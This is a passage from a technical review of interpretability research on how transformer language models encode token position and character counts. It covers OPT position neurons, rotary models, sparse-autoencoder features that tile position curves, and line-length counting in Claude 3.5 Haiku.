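a cosine cut off at an angle ψ on either side of its peak. This is the neuron from the ten-copy example, where cos ψ = 0.8. Working backwards through their equation, α must then be about 0.77, which on a circle with a period of 400 counts two positions as similar when they are less than about 44 tokens apart. The units are all shifted copies of one another because the circle looks the same from every point. The derivation shows only that this shape satisfies a necessary condition for an optimum, but their simulations arrived at it too.

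Symmetry makes the mathematics tractable, but the tiling can survive some loss of symmetry. In further simulations, the units stayed localized when the circle was bent into the outline of a rabbit or when the inputs were moderately unevenly spaced. When the inputs were strongly clustered, however, the units' ranges no longer overlapped, and each unit responded to one cluster. Units trained on 100 photographs of a teapot from different angles also came to respond to overlapping ranges of its orientation.

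The theory may also apply to transformers, because the residual stream can hold negative numbers but ReLU activities can't. If it does, the same pressure to preserve similarity would produce a smooth curve in the residual stream and MLP neurons that fire over overlapping ranges of positions. Position indices are also evenly spaced, which favours ranges over clusters.

But OPT was trained to predict the next token, which doesn't directly require its MLP neurons to preserve similarity or limit the activity at each position, as the theory does. A helix also has two ends, so positions near them lack neighbours on one side and the exact solution for a circle doesn't apply there. The theory lets the number of units grow with the data, whereas OPT-125M has only ten strong oscillatory neurons in its second layer. Sengupta and colleagues warn that too few units can produce hard categories even on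 a circle.

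## Do position neurons persist in larger models and other position schemes?

Voita and colleagues found position neurons in OPT models of every size from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, but the mix of types changes with size. Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models have no oscillatory neurons, only threshold neurons, which switch once, and one-sided neurons, whose tuning curves reach only one extreme. From 13 to 66 billion parameters, the threshold neurons also disappear and one-sided neurons become more common.

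Individual neurons therefore depend less strictly on position as the models grow. Voita and colleagues take this as a hint that larger models abstract away from absolute position and rely on something more meaningful. But their evidence is the shape of the tuning curves, which has at least two other possible explanations. The larger models may have had too little training to develop oscillatory neurons, or they may encode position just as well across many neurons that each respond to it weakly.

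### Changes with depth, and the 350M model

The mix also changes within a model, between the two stages in which the number of position neurons rises and falls. In the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, threshold neurons are the main type in the first stage and oscillatory neurons in the second. In the models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, threshold neurons become less important in the second stage. Oscillatory neurons therefore also appear beyond the layers closest to the position table, although the residual stream could carry an oscillating signal from the table to later layers.

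The final fall fits the probe results of Haviv and colleagues, whose models all lost a significant amount of position information in the last layers, with or without a position scheme.

The 350-million-parameter OPT model places layer normalisation differently from the others and is an exception to several of the OPT patterns. It has position neurons but no dead neurons, and its neurons don't specialise in small groups of tokens as they do in the other models. Voita and colleagues conclude that seemingly minor design choices can change how interpretable a model's components are. This is also a reason to be cautious about extending the OPT trend to other families, which differ from OPT in more than one detail. Without the 350M model, the trend is based on seven models.

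### Oscillatory neurons appear late in training

Voita and colleagues trained their own 125M model on OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data. The model developed oscillatory neurons only between 150,000 and 300,000 batches, but it already had strong position patterns of other types after 50,000. They conclude that learning absolute position takes longer training.

The dataset has only 3 billion tokens, compared with 180 billion for OPT. If each batch has more than 10,000 tokens, or about five full-length inputs, 300,000 batches cover the dataset more than once. The model therefore almost certainly saw the same texts many times. Repetition doesn't seem to be necessary for oscillation, since OPT-125M developed oscillatory neurons on a much larger dataset. Three points in training are too few to tell whether the neurons formed gradually or suddenly.

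The late appearance suggests that the large OPT models may have stopped training too early to develop oscillatory neurons. Voita and colleagues don't report how long each size trained, but if every size went through 180 billion tokens once, that would be 1,440 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 27 for the 6.7-billion model, and fewer than 3 for the largest. Developers also tend to use larger batches for larger models. With half a million tokens per batch, 180 billion tokens make 360,000 batches, but with 4 million they make only 45,000, fewer than the 50,000 after which the small model still had no oscillatory neurons.

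However, batch counts aren't directly comparable across model sizes, because larger models usually learn more from each batch. Too few batches could also explain the missing oscillatory neurons, but less easily the loss of threshold neurons between 13 and 66 billion parameters, since the small model already had very strong position patterns after 50,000 batches. A direct test would be to apply the mutual-information score to several checkpoints of a large model. If oscillatory neurons appeared late there too, training length rather than size would explain the trend.

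### A code spread over many neurons

The test scores each neuron separately, so it can miss position information spread across many neurons. Suppose the probability that a neuron is on rises from 0.4 at the start of the input to 0.6 at the end. Its score is about 0.007, far below the threshold of 0.05, so it would not count as a position neuron. But if a layer has 10,000 such neurons that vary independently around their averages, the fraction that are on at a given token predicts its position with a typical error of about 50 tokens out of 2,048.

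A layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has enough neurons for this. Even where over 70% of its more than 35,000 neurons are dead, about 10,000 remain. But the assumption of independence is optimistic, because the same words affect many neurons at once. This shared variation doesn't average out, so the real error would probably be larger.

The test also misses narrow ranges more often in larger models, because their live neurons fire less often. But it would still detect strong oscillatory neurons like those in OPT-125M if they were on over a substantial part of the input. A shortage of neurons can't explain why the large models lack them either, because ten such neurons would take up very little of a layer with thousands of dead ones.

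A better test would be to train a decoder to predict position from all the neurons in a layer and compare its error across model sizes. If the error stayed the same while the oscillatory neurons disappeared, the larger models would be encoding position as precisely as the smaller ones, but in a different form.

### Do larger models need absolute position less?

Voita and colleagues connect their result with work on length generalisation, which means handling inputs longer than those seen in training. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) trained models of about 107 million parameters on tasks such as copying and addition. For most tasks, they trained on problems of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. The models that did best on the longer problems had either no position scheme or the scheme from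 Google's T5, which adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on the distance between the tokens. Models with fixed sinusoidal position vectors or rotary embeddings generalised poorly.

This suggests why relying less on absolute position could be useful, but it is only weak evidence that large OPT models do so. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared position schemes at one model size. Nearly all of their models were close to perfect on the lengths used in training, so the benefit appeared only on longer inputs. OPT's position table ends at 2,048, and the models were never trained to handle anything longer.

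Haviv and colleagues varied model size and position scheme together, training every model on the same 21 billion tokens in inputs of 1,024 tokens. ALiBi's distance penalty does not give the model absolute positions. The figures are perplexities.

| Parameters | No position scheme | Learned position embeddings | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 22.15 | 22.04 | 19.94 |
| 350M | 16.87 | 16.84 | 15.66 |
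| 760M | 14.29 | 14.21 | 13.53 |
| 1.3B | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.51 |

ALiBi lowers perplexity by 10% in the smallest model but by only 4.5% in the largest, so larger models seem to need less help with distance. Learned embeddings, which store an explicit table of absolute positions, lower it by no more than 0.6% at any size. Their benefit is already so small at 125 million parameters that it could hardly decline with size. The largest of these models also has only 1.3 billion parameters, a size at which OPT still has oscillatory neurons.

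Larger OPT models have fewer neurons that individually mark ranges of positions. We don't yet know whether those models represent position less precisely, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Voita and colleagues suggest.

### Position neurons without position embeddings

Voita and colleagues hypothesised that models without position embeddings encode position through position neurons. The 125M model they trained without these embeddings had no oscillatory neurons, even after 300,000 batches, but it had many other strong position patterns. The experiment confirms that position neurons exist in this model, but not that the model depends on them.

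In such a model, a neuron can get position information only through the causal mask, which lets the token at position t, counting from 1, attend to exactly t tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that one attention head and one MLP are enough to recover t. Their construction uses hand-chosen weights and three entries of the residual stream.

1. The first entry is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the marker that starts the input and 0 for every other token. The third starts at 0.
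2. The head's keys read only the first entry, so all keys are identical. Whatever the query is, the head gives each of the t visible tokens the same weight, 1/t.
3. The values read only the second entry, so the start marker contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0. The weighted sum is 1/t, and the head writes it into the third entry.
4. The MLP converts 1/t into t, which a sufficiently wide MLP can do to a good approximation.

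Later heads can then compute distances. If the token at position t has the query (1, −t) and the token at position i has the key (i, 1), their dot product is i − t, so the attention score falls by one for every token of distance, much as it does in ALiBi.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* describes a shrinking of attention outputs that requires neither training nor a start marker. Small random weights keep all attention scores close to zero, so each head again spreads its attention almost evenly, and the variance of the resulting average at position t is proportional to 1/t.

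Layer normalisation rescales every vector to the same size, but it doesn't erase this signal, because it preserves the ratio between the two parts of the residual stream. One part is the token's own embedding, whose variance doesn't depend on position, and the other is the attention output, whose variance shrinks at later positions. The embedding's share of the total variance therefore grows with position. With the paper's settings (vectors of 768 numbers and weights with a standard deviation of 0.02), that share is about t/(t + 236) at position t, which gives 4% at position 10, 50% at position 236 and 68% at position 512.

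To check that the signal was usable, the paper fed random vectors into an untrained, frozen model and trained a small classifier to predict position from its output. The classifier succeeded, and did better with more layers. In a trained model, the variance still followed the predicted curve in the lowest layer but departed from it in higher layers. Repeated words in real text also weaken the effect. If two randomly chosen tokens are the same word 1% of the time, for example, the squared length of the average falls from 0.020 at position 100 to 0.011 at position 1,000 and 0.0105 at position 2,000, levelling off near 0.01 instead of falling to zero.

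A third possible signal is the similarity between nearby tokens' vectors. Zuo and colleagues compared it with the variance by training probes on inputs of 32 tokens. They trained each probe on the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on 0 to 4 so that it couldn't memorise particular inputs. Similarity to the vector at the last position gave the best predictions in almost every layer. In trained models, from the second layer up, variance did worse than the full vectors.

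### Why threshold neurons but no oscillation

A single MLP neuron cannot use all of these signals directly, because its input is only one token's vector. It cannot compare that vector with another, so attention would first have to add information about their similarity to the token's own vector.

In a random model, shrinking variance can move a neuron's tuning curve towards only one extreme, either always on or always off. The weighted sum that the neuron computes is positive as often as negative at every position, and only its spread changes. If the neuron's constant is positive, the neuron is on slightly more than half the time when the spread is very large and almost always when it is small. If the constant is negative, the frequency falls from just under one half towards zero as the spread shrinks.

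Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction can produce threshold neurons because it moves the average input along a fixed direction. A neuron's threshold can lie anywhere along that direction, with the neuron inactive on one side and active on the other, whatever the text. The model that Voita and colleagues trained has neurons like this, so it probably also has a signal of the second kind. OPT models use a start marker, which makes the construction possible, but nobody has shown that Voita and colleagues' model uses the construction.

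The missing oscillation also makes sense, because 1/t only falls, so a neuron that depends on it can switch only once. Several neurons could combine to form a zigzag, but they would need very accurate thresholds, since positions 400 to 2,048 make up four-fifths of the input but only 0.2% of the range of 1/t. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* argues that a network needs parameters that grow rapidly with t to distinguish neighbouring positions from 1/t, and concludes that this signal is weaker than position embeddings. A learned table has no such limit, since it can place positions 1,500 and 1,501 as far apart as positions 3 and 4.

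Trained models may also have little use for absolute position once they can measure the distance between tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns on SCAN, a dataset of short commands and the action sequences they describe. Models without a position scheme had patterns most like those of models with T5's relative scheme, and least like those of models with absolute or rotary positions. But the comparison used only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so other heads could behave quite differently.

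### Rotary models

Most of the evidence on position neurons comes from GPT-2 and OPT, which have learned position tables. A non-exhaustive search found no repeat of the OPT test on the rotary models Pythia, Llama, Gemma or Qwen. The claim that position neurons change with scale therefore rests on one model family from 2022.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2. In other experiments, they also used EleutherAI's 160-million-parameter Pythia, which uses rotary position embeddings. They found that 1.26% of neurons were universal in Pythia and 1.23% in GPT-2 medium, but they do not report whether any of the Pythia neurons respond to position.

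Rotary models carry some absolute position in the residual stream, as the position means of Llama 2 show, but the rotations alone don't seem to put much there. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* trained probes on fill-in-the-blank models, which have no causal mask. In the rotary version, position explained 6% to 32% of the variation that the probe had to predict, depending on the layer. The version with absolute position embeddings reached 99% in the first two layers measured. Much of the absolute signal in a causal rotary model therefore probably comes from the mask.

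Rotary attention could give a model oscillatory position neurons. Its scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens, but a token's distance from the first token is its absolute position, so a head that attends to the first token can produce a wave. If the mask were the only source of position information, we would expect a rotary model to have only threshold and one-sided position neurons, like the model without position embeddings.

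The absence of oscillatory neurons in models without position embeddings doesn't predict their absence in rotary models, because the rotary formula allows attention itself to oscillate with position. Suppose a head uses only a rotation with a period of 400 tokens. Let its score for the first token be 6 cos(2πn/400) at a distance of n tokens, and let all other scores be zero. The head gives the first token about half of its attention at n = 400, a third at n = 800 and a quarter at n = 1,200, but almost none halfway between these peaks. If the first token has a distinctive value vector, the head's output rises and falls with position, and an MLP neuron that takes that output as input can oscillate too. It is unknown whether any trained model does this.

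*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) gives some reason to expect weaker position signals in rotary models. The paper removed position vectors from a model's activations and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random vectors of the same length. In a model with only absolute position embeddings, removing the position vectors consistently reduced accuracy more. In a model with both absolute and rotary embeddings, the difference disappeared after the second layer. The paper concludes that rotary attention suppresses explicit position directions and moves the information into the queries and keys.

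That conclusion may be too strong. The experiment removed the vectors the model added at the input, so it could miss position information that later layers computed from the mask or rewrote in other directions. A model with two position schemes may also make little use of one that it would use if it had only that one.

One could use a rotary model's weights to look for candidate position neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measures how closely the directions each component writes to match the directions later components read from. It covers single neurons in GPT-2 and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and for GPT-2 it also includes the position table as a source. Pythia is rotary and has no such table, but the mean residual-stream vectors at each position could be used instead to find the neurons best placed to read position. Weight alignment shows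 only which connections are possible, so the candidates would still need the OPT test.

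## Do sparse autoencoders find position ranges or position gradients?

The search for position neurons tests one neuron at a time, so it misses position information in directions that don't align with any single neuron. An SAE can find these directions because it learns its dictionary from the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, SAEs have found both position ranges and position gradients. At the input to the first layer, most position features cover a short range of positions. At layer 8, the two most frequently active features rise or fall gradually across the input.

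### Ranges at the input to the first layer

The input to GPT-2's first layer is the sum of one token embedding and one position embedding. In a short exploratory study in 2024, two researchers examined an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on these inputs from sequences of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so 128 positions give only about 6.4 million possible inputs. The researchers could therefore calculate the features' activations on every possible input instead of relying on a sample of text.

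They expected each feature to depend on either the token or the position, but not both, and found that this was almost entirely true. To pick out the position features, they averaged each feature's activity at each position over all possible tokens, and took the highest of the 128 averages as its score. A feature with an activity of 5 for one token and 0 for all others scores only 0.0001, while a feature with an activity of 1 at position 60 for every token scores at least 1.

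Only about 50 features had high scores. Their activity hardly varied with the token, and together they covered all 128 positions. Most responded to a range of positions, but each of the first few positions had one or more features of its own. The features for early positions also activated more strongly. This fits GPT-2's position table, in which the first few rows are far apart and later neighbouring rows are close together.

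The score doesn't favour ranges, since a feature that rose steadily over all 128 positions would also have a high peak. The ranges are therefore a real property of this SAE, but they can't be units of the model, because no MLP neuron has processed the input at this point. The position vectors lie along a smooth curve, which the SAE has divided into ranges.

### What happened beyond position 128

Before the SAE sets negative values to zero, the input to each position feature is close to a sine wave. The wave rises above zero only once in 128 positions, so the feature is active over a single range of positions. The same mechanism could make an MLP neuron fire over a range of positions, though here researchers have observed the wave and the cut-off directly.

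A feature may appear to cover a single position range only because the window is short. GPT-2 small's helix makes roughly two turns over its 1,024 positions, so position 600 has about the same angle as position 88. A feature that responds to this angle would look like a tile in a 128-position window but like an oscillatory unit over the whole input.

When the researchers ran the SAE on later positions, features for early positions became active. Features for particular words also became unreliable. One that normally detects an arrow in computer code responded to the word fragment "leep" late in the input. The SAE's reconstruction error was larger than that of a random vector of similar length. The SAE had not been trained on the later position vectors, so it had no features for them and had not learned to keep them from activating its existing features.

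SAEs for deeper layers of GPT-2 also fail beyond their training length, but position embeddings may explain less of the failure there, because they make up a much smaller part of the activations. An SAE for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, did not fail in this way. But it was also trained on texts of varying length, so the comparison doesn't show that rotary embeddings made the difference.

### Gradients at layer 8

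In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers. Their SAEs use TopK, which keeps the k largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. The two most frequently active features were the same in SAEs of different sizes. One is active on about 40% of tokens, and more so later in the input. The other is active on about 35%, and more so earlier in the input, apart from the first position.

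The third most frequent feature marks the first position. It is active on about 30% of tokens, but its large values, typically between 14.6 and 14.8, occur only at the first token. Gao and colleagues suspect that its small values elsewhere are interference. How often this feature is active is therefore a poor guide to what it represents.

TopK probably makes the two graded features look more like ranges than they should, since Gao and colleagues think it removes the features' weaker activity. The inputs were 64 tokens long, so if the cut-off were sharp, one feature would be on for the last 26 tokens and the other for the first 22, except the first token. A plot of their on/off states would show two wide tiles with a gap between them, because the gradient is visible only in the strength of their activity.

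The short inputs could also explain why the features are gradients rather than waves. At two turns per 1,024 positions, 64 tokens cover an eighth of a turn, and an arc that short is nearly straight, so one coordinate captures most of it. Since SAE feature activations can't be negative, representing that coordinate takes two features, one for values above the average and one for values below it.

In another informal analysis, a researcher used longer inputs and SAEs for all twelve layers of GPT-2 small. In most layers, the average activity of the features rose and fell about twice over the input, matching the two turns of the helix. The pattern disappeared when the researcher set the position embeddings to zero or shuffled them, so it comes from those embeddings.

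In layers 1 to 3, the average rose and fell four times instead of twice. The researcher wondered whether the model doubles the frequency, but the SAE could also cause the doubling. If one feature is active on the upper half of a wave and another on the lower half, their combined activity peaks twice per cycle.

### Distance from the start of the text, paragraph and sentence

Gradual position directions also occur in Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model with no position table. The evidence comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025), a study of "dense" features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these features were faults of SAE training. The study used publicly available SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer.

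For each dense feature, they measured how far the residual stream extends along the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. They used this measure instead of the feature's activity because the SAE sets weak activity to zero, which would hide part of a gradient. Using 5,000 inputs of 1,024 tokens, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between this measure and each of three distances. ρ is 1 if one quantity always rises as the other rises, and −1 if it always falls. They counted a feature as tracking a distance if ρ was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

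| What the feature tracks | Distance in the test | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the context | From the beginning of the input | Throughout the model |
| Position in the paragraph | From the last newline | Mainly before layer 10 |
| Position in the sentence | From the last full stop | Mainly before layer 10 |

Only features of the first kind represent token position. The other two kinds represent position relative to the structure of the text, which helps a model predict when a sentence should end. One paragraph feature in layer 5 kept its pattern when the researchers inserted extra newlines for formatting, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks and not the newline character. Paragraph and sentence features are hard to tell apart, though, because paragraphs usually end with a full stop.

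The context-tracking features show that a rotary model can carry absolute position in the residual stream from the early layers to the late ones. Song and Zhong's position means for Llama 2 suggested the same, but computing those averages requires knowing each token's position, whereas an SAE found these features' directions without that information. However, a correlation over ordinary text can't fully separate position from wording, because titles and introductions tend to come early. Repeating the test on random tokens, as Song and Zhong did with their position means, would help.

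Passing the threshold of 0.4 also doesn't establish that a direction changes gradually. A direction with one value over the first tenth of the input and another value everywhere else has an absolute correlation with position of 0.52, so it would pass despite changing in a single sharp step. The claim that these features are gradients rests partly on the examples that Sun and colleagues plot.

The method would also miss most ranges. A feature that marks less than a tenth of the input is active too rarely to count as dense, so it isn't tested. A direction that follows a wave with two or more cycles would fail the test, because its correlation with position is at most 0.75 divided by the number of cycles, or 0.375 for two cycles. A helix like GPT-2's would therefore fail. Gemma could contain many range features and oscillating directions in addition to the features Sun and colleagues found.

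### Are dense features artefacts?

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the residual stream or from SAE training. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma, found the space that its dense features span, and removed that space from the activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of sparser features, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. The number of dense features settled within about 100,000 steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

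This is good evidence that something in the residual stream causes dense features, but the evidence isn't specific to position. At layer 25, about 40% of the dense features are partly aligned with directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and about 20% promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. The experiment removed all of these together. A more specific test would remove only the context-tracking directions at an early layer and retrain the SAE there.

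Dense features also tend to come in opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues compared every pair of features by the directions that activate them and by the directions they add to the reconstruction. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner that is nearly opposite in both respects. The pattern appears in GPT-2 as well as Gemma. Such a pair represents one line, with each feature covering one side. We would expect this from an SAE that has found a position coordinate and can't use negative activations.

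The individual directions are less certain than the space they span. Dense features are often active together, so an SAE can reconstruct the same activations with different mixtures of them. Sun and colleagues also explain less than half of the dense features they found. A feature that tracks position could therefore be a mixture of a position direction and something else.

### How a sparsity penalty creates ranges

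Neighbouring positions have very similar vectors, so one feature can serve both positions 80 and 81. Separate features would be nearly identical and would hardly improve the reconstruction. The study of the first-layer SAE gives this as the reason the SAE has fewer position features than positions.

That explains why there isn't one feature per position, but not why an SAE would use 50 features for a curve that mostly lies in three dimensions. A circle shows what the SAE gains. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and n features point in evenly spaced directions around it. Any point can be reconstructed exactly from the two nearest features. Many SAEs have a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, and the average of that sum around the circle is

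(n/π) tan(π/n).

The penalty is 1.27 for four features, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24, and its lowest possible value is 1. Four features are enough to reconstruct every point, but adding more lowers the penalty because each point lies closer to one of the features. Each feature then covers a shorter stretch of the circle.

Limiting the number of active features can create a stronger incentive to divide the circle into ranges. If only one feature may be active at each point, the average squared error is 18% of the squared radius with four features and 0.6% with 24. In both cases, the data form the same smooth circle, and the ranges come from the objective.

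In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found this behaviour in SAEs they trained on points from a circle. As they increased the number of features, each feature covered a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss could keep falling until there were dozens of features on the circle.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied the sparsity instead. They built artificial data from 48 known shapes of eight types, including circles and helices, and trained SAEs with 512 features on mixtures of them. With about four active features per input, a small fixed group of features could reconstruct each shape. The shapes broke up across unrelated groups when fewer features were active, and allowing more made many redundant features active at each point. Examining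 only one of these SAEs could therefore mislead a researcher about the shape of the data.

They found something similar for concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's vectors for calendar years lie on a smooth curve in a PCA plot. SAE features divide that curve into overlapping ranges, and some features are active once every ten years while others indicate the decade. Voita and colleagues propose a similar split between roles for OPT's position neurons. So an SAE can produce features like these from a smooth curve.

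Tiling by SAE features is therefore weak evidence that the model itself tiles position. Position neurons in OPT are stronger evidence, because researchers recorded them directly, without an SAE that could have created the ranges. Gradual SAE features are also more informative than SAE ranges in one respect, because the SAE learns them despite a sparsity penalty that discourages features active on 40% of tokens.

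### When does an SAE leave a curve whole?

Despite the pressure towards ranges, SAEs don't always learn them. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped dividing the shapes into ever smaller pieces. The loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, or four for a circle. The features then seem to act as coordinates, with one feature for each direction along each axis.

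The likely reason is that a narrow range needs a threshold above zero, which makes the range's width depend on the vector's length. A feature that switches on when its weighted sum exceeds 0.8 covers 37 degrees on either side of its preferred direction for vectors of length 1. It covers 66 degrees on either side at length 2 and never switches on at length 0.5. A feature with a threshold of zero covers half the circle at every length.

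This may help explain the contrast between the two results for GPT-2 small. At the input to the first layer, the vector for position 80 is the same in every text, so thresholds work reliably. By layer 8, the position signal can vary with the text. Gao and colleagues also rescale every input to the same length, so the size of the position part depends on the size of everything else. An SAE would then be more likely to use a few broad coordinates.

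However, the two results also differ in the type of SAE and the length of the inputs. No one seems to have trained the same kind of SAE at both layers on all 1,024 positions. If ranges still appeared at the first layer and gradients at layer 8 in that comparison, the varying size of the signal would be a more convincing explanation.

### Do larger dictionaries produce narrower ranges?

A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an artificial example in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features achieves a lower combined training loss than the best dictionary of two features, although the random one was not designed to match the structure of the data. If position features split in this way, each should cover a narrower range of positions as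 the dictionary grows.

Michaud and colleagues analyse how an SAE would divide a limited dictionary between the structures in its data. They write the total loss as

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ),

where pᵢ is how often structure i occurs, nᵢ is the number of features that represent it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it occurs. For something that is simply present or absent, the first feature removes nearly all the avoidable loss and a second adds nothing. On a curve, further features can keep reducing the loss by small amounts. A common curve could therefore take up features that would otherwise represent rarer things.

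Suppose structure i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and its loss falls as n^−β when it has n features. If β is larger than α, the number of different structures the SAE represents grows in proportion to its dictionary size. If β is smaller, the number of structures grows more slowly than the dictionary, because more and more features go to the common curves. In one simulation, where the most common structure was a curve and all the others were either present or absent, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million structures.

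Token position should be an extreme case, because every token has a position and so pᵢ is 1. Yet the first-layer SAE uses only about 50 of its 24,576 features, or 0.2%, for position. This may be because 50 features already bring the average penalty on a circle within 0.13% of its minimum, so another position feature would reduce it very little. The loss on a simple curve follows a power law only briefly before leveling off. Michaud and colleagues found the slow declines that would be a problem mainly in higher-dimensional shapes, where the loss was still falling at 10,000 features.

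The first-layer SAE study predicted that the number of position features would change in a regular way with dictionary size, and suggested position as a simple test case for feature splitting. It reported results for only one dictionary size.

The available evidence suggests that SAEs don't split gradual features. Gao and colleagues found the same two features in SAEs of different sizes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a related network with 30 million features that predicts the outputs of MLP layers instead of rebuilding the residual stream. Its ten most frequently active features include some for content words (such as nouns and verbs), commas and newlines, and the researchers could plausibly interpret six of the ten. They were surprised to find such broad features because they expected a dictionary of that size to split them. These aren't position features, but they show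 that a large dictionary doesn't necessarily split every common feature.

Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of finely divided curves in real SAEs by measuring the cosine similarity between each feature's direction and its nearest neighbour's. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few features had a very close neighbour. In one SAE, the features with a similarity above 0.97 each had a neighbour that was never active, so the two weren't sharing a curve. But features spaced evenly around a circle reach that similarity only when there are at least 26 of them, so a position curve divided into ten or twenty ranges per turn would not have stood out. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs devote too many features to curves.

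### Are ranges still a valid description?

An SAE can describe the model's activations correctly even if the position ranges come from the SAE rather than the model. If a feature is on at positions 80 to 85 and nowhere else in the training window, "this token is at position 80 to 85" is a true and useful description of its activity. Bhalla and colleagues add that an SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve the shape of the curve in the combined activity of its features. They also argue that the same curve can be divided in several equally good ways, which could explain why SAEs trained from different starting values often learn different features.

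But a list of accurate descriptions can leave out the shape of the curve. The researchers who studied the first-layer SAE noted that they could explain each position feature well, but that their explanations didn't include where the feature vectors lie relative to one another. A list of 50 ranges doesn't show that the vectors for neighbouring ranges are similar, that the path bends, or that it eventually returns to nearly the same angle. Someone who knew only the list could not have predicted what would happen beyond position 128.

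The missing shape also matters for interventions. Suppose a researcher tries to make a token at position 20 look as if it were at position 80 by raising the feature for position 80. The residual stream then contains the sum of two position vectors, which may not correspond to any position on the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason changing a single SAE feature often works poorly. Moving along the curve requires lowering some features while raising others.

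To recover a curve from SAE features, researchers need to know which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tested several ways to group features for days, colours and temperatures in Llama. Comparing the features' directions worked poorly because features for distant parts of a curve can point in unrelated directions. Comparing their patterns of joint activity worked better. Features that cover different parts of a curve are rarely active together, while features that act as coordinates for the whole curve often are. The task is easier for position because researchers know the true order and can sort the features by where they peak.

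Retraining the SAE could help show whether a set of ranges comes from the SAE or the model. If the SAE creates the ranges, their edges should move when researchers change the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty or the random starting values. Bhalla and colleagues found that the type of SAE affects how features divide up the days of the week. Ranges that stayed in the same place across many SAEs would more likely reflect something in the model, such as neurons that switch at those positions and write their output into the residual stream.

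## What does counting characters in a line show about tiled codes?

Researchers have studied tiles and smooth curves together most closely for character count, the number of characters since the last line break, rather than for token position. In a line that begins "Four score and", the character count at the end of "and" is 14, whatever the word's token position. The model has to compute this count because its input doesn't include token lengths. The results show how a set of ranges and a smooth curve can both describe the same activations, but they can't settle how models encode token position.

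*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed-weight model from Anthropic, on text with a maximum line width. To predict the next line break, the model must infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and determine whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its full stop and the preceding space. The model should therefore break the line, though a shorter word such as "tin" would fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Claude predicted breaks in the right places with high probability.

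### Ten ranges along one curve

The researchers searched a dictionary of 10 million features, learned by a relative of the SAE called a crosscoder, for features whose average activity varies strongly with character count. They found ten with smooth, overlapping tuning curves. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. For most character counts, two features are active, and the ranges get wider towards the end of long lines.

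They then averaged the layer-2 residual stream at each count from 1 to 150, much as Song and Zhong did for token positions. Six principal components account for 95% of the variance of these averages. The averages lie on a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

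Two experiments show that the model uses this subspace. Deleting the main components in one early layer greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" prompt, the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, and changing only the six-dimensional part was enough.

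Both experiments act on the whole subspace. They would work whether later layers respond to separate ranges or to gradual movement along the curve, so they don't favour either description.

### Ringing

The average vectors for neighbouring counts are similar. As the counts get further apart, the cosine similarity between their vectors becomes negative, then positive again. The paper calls this ringing, a term from signal processing for the ripples around a sharp peak.

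Ringing appears when a code has too few dimensions, as in the paper's example of points on a ring that should resemble only their neighbours. With 150 points, five dimensions have room for only five mutually perpendicular vectors, so most distant pairs must have some similarity, positive or negative. If each point should resemble hardly any neighbours, the best five-dimensional approximation keeps a constant and the two slowest waves, each with a sine and a cosine. Two points separated by an angle θ then have similarity

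(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

This falls from 1 to 0 at a distance of 30 points and reaches −0.25 at about 43. It returns to 0 at 60 and rises to 0.2 at 75, on the opposite side of the ring.

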